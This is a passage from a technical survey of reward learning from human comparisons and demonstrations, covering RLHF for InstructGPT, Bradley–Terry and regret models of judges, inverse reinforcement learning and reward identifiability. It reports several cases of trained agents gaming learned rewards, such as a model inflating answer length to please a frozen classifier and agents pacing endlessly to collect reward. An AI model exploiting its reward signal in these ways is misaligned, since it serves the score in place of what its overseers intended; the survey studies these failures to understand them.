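Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time. A program cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and a person compared the clips in each pair. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while the agent trained on the reward model's current predictions. As the agent's behaviour changed, it supplied new clips to compare. To pick informative pairs, they trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks,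 this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

The agents never received the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the game screens and removed rules that would have revealed the goal, such as ending the episode when a robot falls.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
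| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but often short of training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned with under an hour of feedback |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the episode |

The last three behaviours had no ready-made reward, and the researchers judged the clips themselves. Most of the other comparisons came from contractors, who took three to five seconds over each. No experiment with human judges needed more than about five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The evidence from human judges is limited, however, because each result in the first two rows comes from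 a single run per task.

Christiano and colleagues also replaced the human with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped. On the robotics tasks, fitting the model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the clips' exact total rewards. They attribute this to the totals varying widely in scale, which makes them hard to predict.

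The reward model needed human comparisons from throughout training. When they were all collected at the start, the model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents trained with such a model learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

### A score for a whole answer

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same loss to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Training had three steps:

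1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce answers that the contractors wrote. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model trains on the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model writes answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model. This step used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

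A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model reads a prompt x and a complete answer y and gives a single score r(x, y), which takes the place of the sum over a segment. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other, and σ here is the logistic function. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled them in with the rest, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

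In the third step, the model does not train on the score alone. It maximises, on average,

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

where π is the model in training and π_SFT is the model it started from. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty for that answer is β log 10, or about 2.3β. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards answers unlike those that the contractors compared, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

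In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

In their 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues describe later reward-modelling methods that also record how strongly the judge prefers one answer. For example, "slightly better" might get a label of 0.75 instead of 1. With that label, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1, so training no longer pushes them apart without limit. Other methods model a whole ranking, take some of the judgements from AI models, or train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Sun and van der Schaar point out that rules can check the answers in mathematics and coding tasks, so learned reward models matter most where no such rule exists.

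### What judges cannot see

People can reward only what they notice. The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty before running their experiments because nobody can see torque in a video. Their success on these tasks therefore does not show that comparisons can teach an agent about things the judge cannot see. When people judge text, they may not know what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and could only infer the intention from the words.

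One way to improve human feedback is to give judges more information. Christiano and colleagues had contractors play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and found that the reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a short one. Even so, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors could also answer "can't tell", but this prevents errors in the reward model only when judges realise that they are missing something. Otherwise they choose whichever clip looks better, and the model learns to reward behaviour for how it looks.

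### How judges err

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward between two clips grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. The table shows how much this assumption reduces the effect of a surprising answer.

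| Difference in total reward | Chance of choosing the better clip | The same with 10% random answers | Loss if the judge chooses the worse clip | The same with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 5.01 | 2.88 |

Without the correction for judges' mistakes, the model underestimates large reward differences. If judges pick the wrong clip by mistake 5% of the time, even a far better clip wins only 95% of its comparisons, so the estimated difference is log 19, or about 2.9, however large the true difference is.

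*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that the designer does not know how the judges are irrational, and that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. Some wrong guesses matter little. If judges are half as sensitive to reward as the model assumes, the inferred reward differences will be half as large, which leaves the best policy unchanged (with a drift penalty, the designer would also have to halve β). A shared bias is more serious. If all the judges are drawn to confident wording, more comparisons only increase the model's confidence that such wording is good. *B-Pref* suggests modelling the judge's irrationality, but comparisons alone may not show which part of a preference is bias.

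### One reward for many judges

Suppose 60 judges out of 100 firmly want short answers and 40 firmly want long ones. A reward model trained on their choices scores the short answer higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if the 60–40 split came from 100 identical judges who could barely tell the two answers apart. An agent that maximises this score gives everyone short answers, including the 40 who dislike them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no true reward to find where preferences are subjective and inconsistent.

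Annotators often disagree in practice. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned preferences the contractors shared, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

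The reward model did more than memorise individual tastes. But because the new contractors came from the same vendors as the old ones, the test could not show whether other populations would agree. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have matched the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

### What happens after the clip

Adding up the rewards in a segment assumes that people judge it the same way, giving every moment equal weight and ignoring what happens after the segment ends. Suppose one clip shows a robot walking steadily, and another shows it walking slightly faster but starting to topple at the end. If the reward is for speed, the second clip has the higher total, yet many people would choose the first. Knox and Stone built TAMER on the idea that trainers judge actions by their long-run effects. If people comparing clips do the same, it is a mistake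 to interpret their choices as comparisons of summed immediate reward.

Christiano and colleagues tried to make people's judgments fit the model by telling contractors to decide only on events they saw in the clip, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. It is hard to know how well people can follow such an instruction. Other researchers have changed the model instead. Yu and colleagues describe one method that learns a weight for each step, so that a few critical moments can decide a comparison, and another that assumes people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. The problem is milder for a single answer from a language model, because the judge can read to the end and the language model receives no reward afterwards.

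## Demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about the same reward

In both the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain that the models share this form because in both cases a person picks from a set of options and tends, imperfectly, to pick one with a high reward.

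### Feedback as a choice

To read feedback in this way, a learner needs a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have picked, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory so that it has a reward. The person picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the total reward of a trajectory and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best one takes nearly all the probability. This form is known as a softmax, and Jeon and colleagues call feedback that fits it a reward-rational choice.

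For a comparison, C contains the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The options are already trajectories in both cases, so the grounding function leaves them unchanged. For other kinds of feedback, it maps the options to trajectories. With a robot's off switch, the options are to press it or leave it alone. Pressing it maps to a trajectory in which the robot stands still from that moment on, and leaving it alone maps to whatever the robot was about to do, so a press is evidence that standing still was better. Praise can mean that the robot's behaviour was better than the trainer expected, and criticism that it was worse. Under that interpretation, the model accounts for a trainer's rising standards, which cause trouble for a learner that treats approval as a fixed score.

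If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by an average of ε, we can use the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes nothing else about those choices. Jeon and colleagues show that this distribution has the exponential form of the softmax, and that a larger ε means a smaller β. Ziebart and colleagues had used the same principle for paths on a road map. The principle is a reason to use the softmax when we know little about a person's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern.

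### The same formula with different options

If β = 1, C contains every path, and the reward of a path ζ is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f_ζ, the formula becomes exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), the path probability in maximum-entropy IRL. If C instead contains two segments, it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula.

The two models also agree with each other. Suppose an expert demonstrates a task many times, and we keep only the recordings that show either trajectory A or trajectory B. The share showing A is

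P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)],

because Z appears in both probabilities and cancels. This is exactly the probability that a judge with the same β would prefer A to B.

Suppose a task allows three trajectories, with returns of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials add up to 11.11.

| Trajectory | Return | Exponential of return | Chance that an expert demonstrates it | Chance that a judge prefers the best trajectory to it |
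|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | – |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Worst | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

Demonstrations and comparisons give a reward model different amounts of information about each trajectory. If a model with these estimates is trained on a demonstration of the best trajectory, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each return is +0.33 for the best trajectory, −0.24 for the second and −0.09 for the worst. If it is instead trained on a judge's preference for the best over the second, the gradient is +0.27 for the best, −0.27 for the second and zero for the worst. A demonstration is evidence against every alternative at once, but it usually takes more effort to produce than a comparison. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two routes that both reach the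 goal can show that the robot should avoid the rug, but gives no information about the value of reaching the goal. A demonstration gives information about both, because many of the routes the person could have shown stop short of the goal.

This extra information depends on knowing the alternatives. Adding 100 more trajectories with a return of 0 to the example lowers the chance that the expert demonstrates the best one from 0.67 to 0.07, but the chance that a judge prefers it to the second-best stays at 0.73. A learner that works from demonstrations must therefore sum over everything the expert might have done, which makes the inner loop of IRL computationally demanding. A learner that works from comparisons needs to sum only over the trajectories shown to the judge.

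Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can also get the choice set wrong. Suppose the person is physically unable to perform the best of three trajectories. They will demonstrate the second-best 73% of the time, the worst 27% of the time and the best never. A learner that assumes all three were available will lower its estimate of the best trajectory's return without limit. The same person might still prefer the best trajectory if they saw a video of it.

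If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward, the probabilities of the pieces multiply, so a learner can fit one reward to demonstrations and comparisons together by adding up the log-probabilities. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this for demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. It models some of these as something other than a choice between trajectories. For example, the chance of a stop grows with the agent's accumulated shortfall, and a demonstrator chooses one action at a time, with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the optimal Q-value. A learner that assumes one reward behind all the data still has to choose between such models of the person, and the choice can change the result. In the example of the driver with three equally good routes, assuming that the driver chose turn by turn led to a different inferred reward than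 assuming that the driver chose a whole route.

### Treating the expert as the winner

Nobody can list every answer that an expert might have written to a question. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, replace the full choice set with trajectories that the learner has to hand. They assume that a demonstration τ_E is better than anything the agent has done itself, and minimise

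−log { exp R(τ_E) / [exp R(τ_E) + Σ exp R(τ_k)] },

where the sum runs over the agent's own trajectories τ_k, and β is 1. With a single agent trajectory, this is the Bradley–Terry loss with the expert as the winner. No judge has compared the two. The learner takes the result for granted.

The gradient shows how close this comes to IRL. For a reward model R with adjustable parameters, the maximum-entropy gradient for one demonstration is the gradient of R at the demonstration minus its average over the behaviour that the current reward predicts. If an agent trained on the current reward supplies one sample τ_M to stand in for that average, the learner moves its parameters along

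∇R(τ_E) − ∇R(τ_M).

The comparison loss moves them along

(1 − p) [∇R(τ_E) − ∇R(τ_M)],

where p is the probability that the reward model already gives to the expert winning. For any one pair, the direction is the same. The comparison loss just gives less weight to pairs that the model already gets right, such as a weight of 0.27 when p is 0.73. The argument assumes that the agent's samples reflect the current reward, so the learner needs fresh pairs as the agent changes.

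The assumption that the expert is always better than the agent becomes less accurate as the agent improves, since an agent that has caught up with the expert is still ranked below it in every comparison. Brown and colleagues similarly assume that recordings of failed attempts are worse than the agent's own behaviour. This assumption failed in Cliffwalking, a grid world with a cliff along one edge, where the agent's behaviour could easily be as bad as the recorded failures, so they ranked the failures only against the successful demonstrations.

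A classifier can also supply the reward, as in Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) applies this idea to language models. If D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the expert, rather than the model, wrote an answer, the reward is log D − log(1 − D). When there are equal numbers of expert and model answers and D is exact, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability of giving that answer to the model's. In a later survey, Sun and van der Schaar classify RLHF itself as a kind of IRL because the methods have so much in common.

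### Quality or authorship

In ordinary preference data, the same model writes both answers, so the judge's choice can't depend on who wrote them. When an expert writes one and the model writes the other, the reward model can use any difference to tell them apart. A favourite verb or a habit of using bullet points may identify the expert more reliably than the quality of the advice. Sun and van der Schaar argue that fine-tuning the model on the expert's answers before comparing it with the expert worsens this problem. The fine-tuned model is closer to the expert in quality, so style makes up more of the remaining difference.

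To fix this, they use answers from the fine-tuned model as winners and answers from the same model before fine-tuning as losers, leaving the expert's text out of the pairs. Both answers come from closely related models, so much of the difference between them reflects what the model learned from the demonstrations. In tests on harmless and helpful answers, with demonstrations written by GPT-4, this reward model was better at picking good answers than those trained on the expert's own text. They also had it and a reward model trained on human preferences each pick the best of several answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the demonstration-based model's picks for harmlessness (42% to 23%) and the preference-based model's picks for helpfulness (38% to 32%), with the rest tied. Because GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, it may have favoured its own style.

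More recent experiments show that a classifier can be good at recognizing who wrote an answer but much worse at judging its quality. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained one classifier for answers written for adults and another for answers written for children. Both used eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and an AI model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Given a random answer by the expert (the AI model GPT-5.1) and a random one by a weaker model, the classifiers scored the expert's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They were much less useful for choosing among the weaker model's own answers. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates beat a random one in only 58% of comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the candidates were too alike for any choice to help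 much. Still, telling the expert from the weaker model is easier than ranking one model's answers, and training depends only on the ranking.

They then fine-tuned another model on the demonstrations and trained it to score highly on a classifier that they had fitted once and frozen. The classifier gave longer answers higher scores, and the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the classifier scored the model's answers above the expert's about 92% of the time. When an AI judge compared the model with the original, untuned one, however, its win rate was 58%, compared with 79% for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone.

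When Wiliński and colleagues instead kept refitting the classifier on the model's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 86%. This fits the gradient argument, which requires the losing samples to come from the current agent. Removing length from the frozen classifier's features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 84%, but it requires knowing in advance which feature the model will exploit.

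Pairs of expert and model answers can also give poor results with a method that has no reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself to make the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser. Wiliński and colleagues ran DPO on such pairs and got a win rate of 47%, no better than the original model. DPO reached 82% when it started from the fine-tuned model.

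When a program can check answers, the classifier doesn't have to judge correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model's answer only if it passes an automatic check, and trains the classifier to separate human answers from model answers that have passed. The classifier therefore learns how people write a correct answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead labels the model's correct answers as expert answers when training the classifier.

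### What unlimited data would leave open

All these difficulties involve limited data or doubtful assumptions about people. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what would remain unknown about the reward without these difficulties. They assume that people behave exactly as the model predicts, that the learner knows β, and that data is unlimited. Even then, the learner cannot distinguish between two rewards that would produce identical data.

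In the table, an impossible step is one the environment never produces, and an unreachable step is one the agent cannot encounter from any starting state.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes softmax mistakes | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average; any change to unreachable steps |
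| Demonstrations by a perfect expert who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
| Comparisons of segments, with softmax mistakes | Any change to impossible steps |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with softmax mistakes | Potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable steps |
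| Comparisons of segments, without mistakes | Multiplying by a positive number; any change to impossible steps; in some tasks, other changes that keep the order of the step rewards and leave zero at zero |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without mistakes | At least multiplying by a positive number, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change to unreachable steps |

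Shaping doesn't affect noisy demonstrations because the expert's choices depend on advantages, which shaping leaves unchanged. Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes doesn't affect them either if the average stays the same, because the expert acts before knowing the outcome. Suppose a robot sends parcels down a ramp, and half of them break. The average reward is 1 whether the robot gets 2 for an intact parcel and 0 for a broken one, 1 for either, or, perversely, 0 for an intact parcel and 2 for a broken one. An expert would use the ramp equally often under all three rewards. A judge who compares clips can see whether the parcel broke, so the judge's choices would soon reveal which reward is right.

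Shaping changes the return of every whole trajectory by −Φ(s₀), because the sum in the shaping theorem telescopes. Comparisons between whole trajectories therefore do not change if all starting states have the same potential. A segment that stops partway also keeps the term for its last state, which differs from one segment to another, so comparisons of segments reveal the shaping. In language-model training, judges compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices cannot reveal an amount added equally to the reward of every answer to that prompt. This does no harm, because the model never has to choose between prompts.

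The proof that noisy comparisons of segments fully determine the reward for every possible step relies on letting a judge compare a single step with an empty segment. If the judge prefers the step 73% of the time and β is 1, the reward for that step must be 1. Real judges usually compare clips of similar length. If the two clips always have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to both totals, so the comparisons can't be used to detect the constant. The constant doesn't change which behavior is best if every episode has the same length. But in the corridor, where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 makes it +1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

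As with demonstrations, mistakes that follow a regular pattern show how large the differences in reward are, so comparisons without mistakes fit a wider range of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring the size of these differences depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes and on seeing each comparison many times.

### When the ambiguity matters

A designer doesn't need the exact reward if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the environment doesn't change, noisy comparisons and all three standard kinds of demonstration (from a perfect expert and from two models of a noisy one) determine enough about the reward to find an optimal policy. For noisy demonstrations, this is because the rewards that fit the data differ only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, neither of which changes which policies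 are optimal.

Error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best choice even here if outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example, the three trajectories have returns of 2, 1 and 0. If the agent can either have the second for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst, it should decline the gamble, which has an expected return of 0.8. But the ranking of the trajectories would be the same if the best had a return of 10, and then the gamble would have an expected return of 4 and the agent should take it. Asking people to compare gambles would distinguish the two cases because, by a classical result in utility theory, such answers determine the returns up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

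Imperfect training can also cause problems, because two rewards may share an optimal policy but rank other policies differently. One may penalize a crash heavily and the other only slightly, and perfect demonstrations may not distinguish them. An agent that reaches the optimum will not crash under either reward, but one that falls slightly short may crash often under the second. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, as shaping does.

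The ambiguity matters most when the environment changes, as when a robot trains in a simulator and then works in a real building. If a new ramp breaks only 10% of the parcels, the three rewards that explained the expert's behaviour equally well now give the ramp average rewards of 1.8, 1 and 0.2. If another route is worth 1.5, only the first reward favours the ramp. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, then for any value, some reward that fits the old data perfectly gives the action that value on average. The theorem covers every data source that depends on the reward only through Q-values, including all the kinds of demonstration in the table.

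The theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome of a step, but a reward that depends only on the state and action can also fail when the controls change. In the corridor, a noisy expert behaves identically whether every step gives a reward of −1 or pressing "forward" gives 0 and pressing "back" gives −2, because the second reward is a shaped version of the first. If the controls are then reversed so that "forward" moves the agent away from the goal, the agent should press "back" and walk to the goal under the first reward, but it does best to press "forward" forever under the second. The shaping would have stayed harmless if it had depended on the cells the agent moves between instead of the buttons it presses.

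Noisy comparisons are safer in principle when the environment changes. They determine the reward for each outcome, at least up to shaping that depends on the states before and after a step, so the learned reward remains valid for any step that was possible in the old environment. They don't constrain the reward for steps that are possible only in the new one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data narrows down the reward more than either source alone if each provides information that the other does not. However, unlimited noisy comparisons of segments already determine everything about the reward that demonstrations could. So if adding demonstrations to comparisons improves results in experiments, the reason must be limited data, a limited range of questions, or a wrong model of the judges.

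Demonstrations from several environments also help identify the reward. If the expert's choices show that the old ramp is worth 1 on average and the new one 1.8, the only rewards that fit both values, ignoring differences due to shaping, are 2 for an intact parcel and 0 for a broken one.

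## Why learned rewards often come out already shaped

In practice, rewards learned from either demonstrations or comparisons of segments tend to be the true reward plus a shaping term. With demonstrations, this happens because the expert's choices depend on advantages, and even unlimited demonstrations can't show whether a reward contains a shaping term. Comparisons can show this if people judge a segment by its total reward. The likely reason a shaping term still appears is that people don't judge segments this way.

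### Judging by regret

Suppose one clip shows an agent in the corridor taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Every step has a reward of −1, so both clips total −2. A model based on total reward therefore predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but almost anyone would choose the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to argue that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones.

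The regret of a single step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where the star marks values under an optimal policy. This is the optimal advantage A*(s, a) with its sign reversed, so it is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 becomes

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)]).

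In the corridor, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. The two clips therefore have regrets of 0 and 4, and the model gives a 98% chance that a person will choose the first.

If the outcome of every action is certain, the values in the middle of a segment cancel and its regret is

V*(first state) − [total reward + V*(last state)].

A person who judges a segment by its regret considers where it starts and ends as well as the reward in between, so a clip that ends with a robot starting to topple has high regret even though the fall comes later. When outcomes depend on luck, regret depends on the decision rather than the result, so buying a winning lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one.

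### An advantage used as a reward

In a follow-up, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, work out what the standard training method produces if people judge by regret:

1. The reward model gives each step a number and adds the numbers up over a segment. Training adjusts them until the differences between segments predict people's choices. Nothing in the loss requires the numbers to be rewards.
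2. If people's choices depend on summed advantages, the optimal advantages fit the choices best.
3. The agent then trains on these numbers as its reward. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can have a return above 0. A policy achieves 0 only by always taking actions that are optimal in the original task, so the optimal policies stay the same.
4. The advantage A*(s, a) is the average of R + γV*(s′) − V*(s) over the possible next states. This is the true reward with potential-based shaping, and the potential is V*, the choice that Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out.

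In the corridor, the advantages are 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back. These are the same rewards that shaping by distance gave, so the judges supplied the shaping without being asked to.

Knox and colleagues tested learning speed in 100 small grid worlds, with 100,000 simulated regret-based comparisons in each. Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward, and even less with the exact advantage. An agent could also skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, much as a TAMER agent does with predicted approval.

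The same reasoning suggests a different interpretation of how companies train chatbots. A reward model scores one reply, and training treats the conversation as if it ended there, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply affects later turns. If the score is instead an optimal advantage, it already includes those effects, and the discount factor makes no difference because the best later replies have an advantage of zero.

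### When circling pays

The third step of the argument requires the highest advantage in every state to be exactly zero, but comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the constant added at each step. The table shows the effects of different constants in the corridor.

| Constant added to each step | Forward step | Backward step | Five steps to the goal | One step forward and one back |
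|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2.5 | −1 |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +7.5 | +1 |

If the step penalty is 1 and the learned reward adds 1.5 to every step, pacing back and forth earns 1 per round trip, so an agent can collect reward without limit by never reaching the goal. With a step penalty of 0.01, overestimating each step by just over 0.01 would be enough to give pacing a positive reward. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state is unaffected, because the same constant raises every action's score.

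Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned advantage in 1,080 runs on 90 grid worlds. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the largest total score around any loop correctly predicted which way did better. When that total is positive, an agent that adds up the scores avoids finishing, which is harmful if the task has a goal to reach. A negative total makes the agent finish, which is harmful if the task is to keep going.

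One remedy is to extend clips past the goal, with the agent staying in a final state where it receives zero reward. Comparisons that include these steps give the model a reference point for zero. In tests, they moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way there. Subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state would make the highest exactly zero, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the task if people had in fact judged by total reward.

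Comparisons also give little information about how a segment's total divides among its steps. A two-step segment with a total advantage of −2 could contain one perfect step and one bad one, or two mediocre ones. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the scores of single steps unreliable, although most methods train the agent on them. Their method scores whole segments instead and makes all the actions in a high-scoring segment more probable. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks in which a program supplied the comparisons.

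### Evidence from human judges

To test the regret model on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most steps cost 1 or 2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by playing and then compared pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

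On choices held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the total-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual choice. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well. Clearer evidence is that, among pairs of routes with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the route that had improved the van's position more.

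The better fit helped most when data was scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, while with about 180 or more, both models always did. If anything, the test favored the total reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help it. Without that batch, the resulting policy was worse than moving at random.

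People's judgements also depend on how researchers word the question and train them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and again found that people leaned towards regret without prompting. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small shift towards total reward. Training people to calculate one quantity or the other had a larger effect. But people trained to use regret did not follow it more closely in a new game, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. In that experiment, untrained people still matched the regret model better than people trained to use total reward matched the total-reward model.

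These results suggest that Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only the events in a clip could have had some effect, but probably did not get their contractors to judge clips by adding up the rewards in them. However, the evidence is limited to grid worlds whose rewards the participants had learned beforehand, and the experiments on training and question wording had only nine or ten people in each group.

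### What the judge must know

The regret model assumes that the judge can recognise the best action, which is doubtful for tasks that people cannot do well themselves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead imagine how the particular agent would act from there. In a human study, they changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities. In their example, a judge who imagines a perfect driver prefers a short road along a cliff to a longer road inland, but an imperfect driver that learns from this preference may go over the edge.

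A reward learned under a wrong belief about the agent can still lead to the right behavior. The advantages of any policy, including an imagined one, equal the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is that policy's value function. If the model learns these advantages exactly and the agent trains on them to convergence, the best policies are the same as under the true reward. The wrong belief can do harm when there are too few comparisons, or when the agent takes the highest-scoring action without allowing for its own later mistakes.

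A wrong belief about the environment is more serious. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure at the right-hand end of a grid. A person who believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer a move to the left. If the grid has no such shortcut, a learner that treats the person's choices as reflecting true advantages will infer a large reward on the left. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between total reward and regret, partly because it would require the person judging to know less about how the environment works.

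### A reward inside fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations also produces a shaped reward. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fine-tuning objective is a special case of IRL, so the fine-tuned model's probabilities contain a reward for every token.

Let the state s be the prompt and the text so far, the action a the next token, and s′ the text with that token added. Assume that the expert chooses tokens with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), as in the maximum-entropy model. Then

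log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a token always has the same result, so without discounting

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The log-probability of a token is therefore its reward plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential.

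Suppose a question has three possible answers, which receive rewards of 2, 1 and 0 on completion. The best two start with the same token, and the worst is a single token.

| Answer | Reward at the end | Log-probability of first token | Log-probability of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Second | 1 | −0.09 | −1.31 | −1.41 |
| Worst | 0 | −2.41 | – | −2.41 |

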